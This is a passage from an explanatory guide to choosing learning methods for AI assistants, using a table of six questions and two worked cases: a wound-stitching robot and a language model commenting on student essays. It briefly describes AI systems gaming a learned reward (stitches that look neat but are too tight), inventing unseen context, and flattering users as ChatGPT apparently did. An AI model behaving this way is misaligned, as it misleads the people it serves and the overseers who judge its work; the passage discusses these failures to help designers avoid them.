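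This rule differs from asking the question that reduces uncertainty most. Asking about the colour of the parcel's ribbon might remove a lot of uncertainty, but it has no value if the robot would take the same route whatever the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. Language models played the users in these tests, so it is still unknown how well the method predicts real people's answers.

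*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next, without estimating what she wants. It avoids inferring rewards because even slightly wrong ones can lead an assistant to do serious harm.

### Six questions

The six questions below are for choosing a method once a difficulty has been diagnosed. Their order is a judgement call, and so is treating them separately, since the answers often interact.

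| Question | If yes | If no | What the advice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher good enough? | Clone her | Filter her demonstrations, or learn a reward from rankings or comparisons | Theorems for cloning, experiments for beating the teacher |
| Do the recordings cover the states the learner will reach, including recoveries? | Plain cloning may be enough | Collect data where the learner goes | Theorems and experiments |
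| Can the learner practise under supervision or in a good simulator? | Use corrections, GAIL or fresh comparisons | Stay close to the recorded behaviour | Theorems and experiments |
| Can somebody undo its mistakes? | Let it err, then correct it | Stop it before the mistake, and practise elsewhere | A theorem for the value of corrections, judgement for the alternative |
| Is judging easier than doing, and can the judge see what matters? | Learn a reward from comparisons | Rely on demonstrations | Experiments for the first half, a theorem for the second |
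| Is a confident mistake cheap? | Optimise, and accept corrections later | Limit the optimisation, and ask first | Theorems for the limits, judgement for where to set them |

The theorems hold only under conditions that a designer has to check. Foster and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires discrete actions. Most of the experiments cover only a few kinds of task.

Answering "no" to both the first and fifth questions is a bad sign for any method. If the teacher performs badly and nobody can tell a good result from a poor one, the designer needs better teachers or better measurements before the choice of algorithm matters much.

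A rough calculation helps with the last question. Suppose a mistake would cause a loss L, the learner estimates its probability as p, and an answer would prevent it. Asking is then worthwhile when p × L exceeds the burden of the question. But the estimate of p may be far too low in an unfamiliar state, where a learner can be wrong and very sure of itself, so a designer who fears a particular disaster should add a fixed rule, such as a region the robot may not enter without permission.

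### Stitching a wound

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to close simple wounds, and an experienced surgeon will teach it. Matching her skill would be a success, so cloning is the natural place to start. She should steer the robot's arms and watch through its cameras, so that her demonstrations rely only on movements the robot can make and things it can see.

Coverage is the main difficulty, because her recordings will contain few recoveries and her movements are continuous. She can record some stitches that begin from a badly placed needle, and the robot can commit to short sequences of movements, as Simchowitz and colleagues' results suggest. It can then practise on artificial skin while she marks the right movement wherever it goes wrong. This practice should come before the robot operates on any patient, because a misplaced stitch in artificial skin wastes a minute, whereas a torn vessel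 in a patient might be impossible to undo.

A learned reward is less attractive. The surgeon can compare photographs of finished stitches, but the photographs may not show how tight the thread is under the skin or how the wound will heal. A policy that maximised her ratings could learn to make stitches that look neat but are too tight. The hospital could still use a learned score to decide when the robot should stop and call her, as Li and colleagues did with their progress score.

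Suppose a tear in a patient is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. The robot should ask for help whenever it estimates the chance of a tear at more than one in a thousand. A clone's confidence is unlikely to be accurate at that level, so the surgeon should supervise every stitch at first, however certain the robot appears. The ratio is invented, but any plausible one leads to the same advice.

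### Commenting on an essay

Suppose instead that a school wants a language model to comment on students' drafts. The teachers vary in skill and write worse comments at the end of a long evening. Any draft also allows many different good comments, so there is little point in matching how often a teacher makes each one. Carefully chosen examples can still teach the model the format and tone. The school should remove comments that depend on something the model can't see, such as a conversation in class, or the model may learn to invent such conversations.

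Judging is probably easier than writing here, because a tired teacher who would struggle to write a useful page can still say which of two pages is more useful. The model can write as many practice comments as the school likes without anyone sending them to a student. After the first fine-tuning, the school can therefore collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and repeat this as the comments change. A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model would slow any drift into odd behaviour.

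Raters may judge the wrong thing. Students may prefer praise, and teachers may prefer comments that sound thorough, just as ChatGPT's users seem to have preferred flattery. A better test is to compare the drafts students write after reading the comments, with the source of the comments hidden. This takes longer, so the school might test only a small sample and stop training when the revised drafts stop improving, even if the learned reward is still rising.

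A single bad comment does little harm, because the student can ignore it or reply. If she asks for "help with this draft", the model can comment on the argument without asking first, and she can reply if she only wanted the spelling checked. A bias repeated across thousands of drafts is more serious, since no single student would see the pattern. Somebody at the school therefore has to read the comments in bulk, even if students can easily correct the model and it asks clarifying questions.

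Different circumstances would reverse either choice. If the school wanted comments on a single standard exercise and had one excellent teacher, cloning her might be enough. If the hospital had a simulator that predicted healing accurately, the robot could practise against that prediction and might learn to stitch better than the surgeon.
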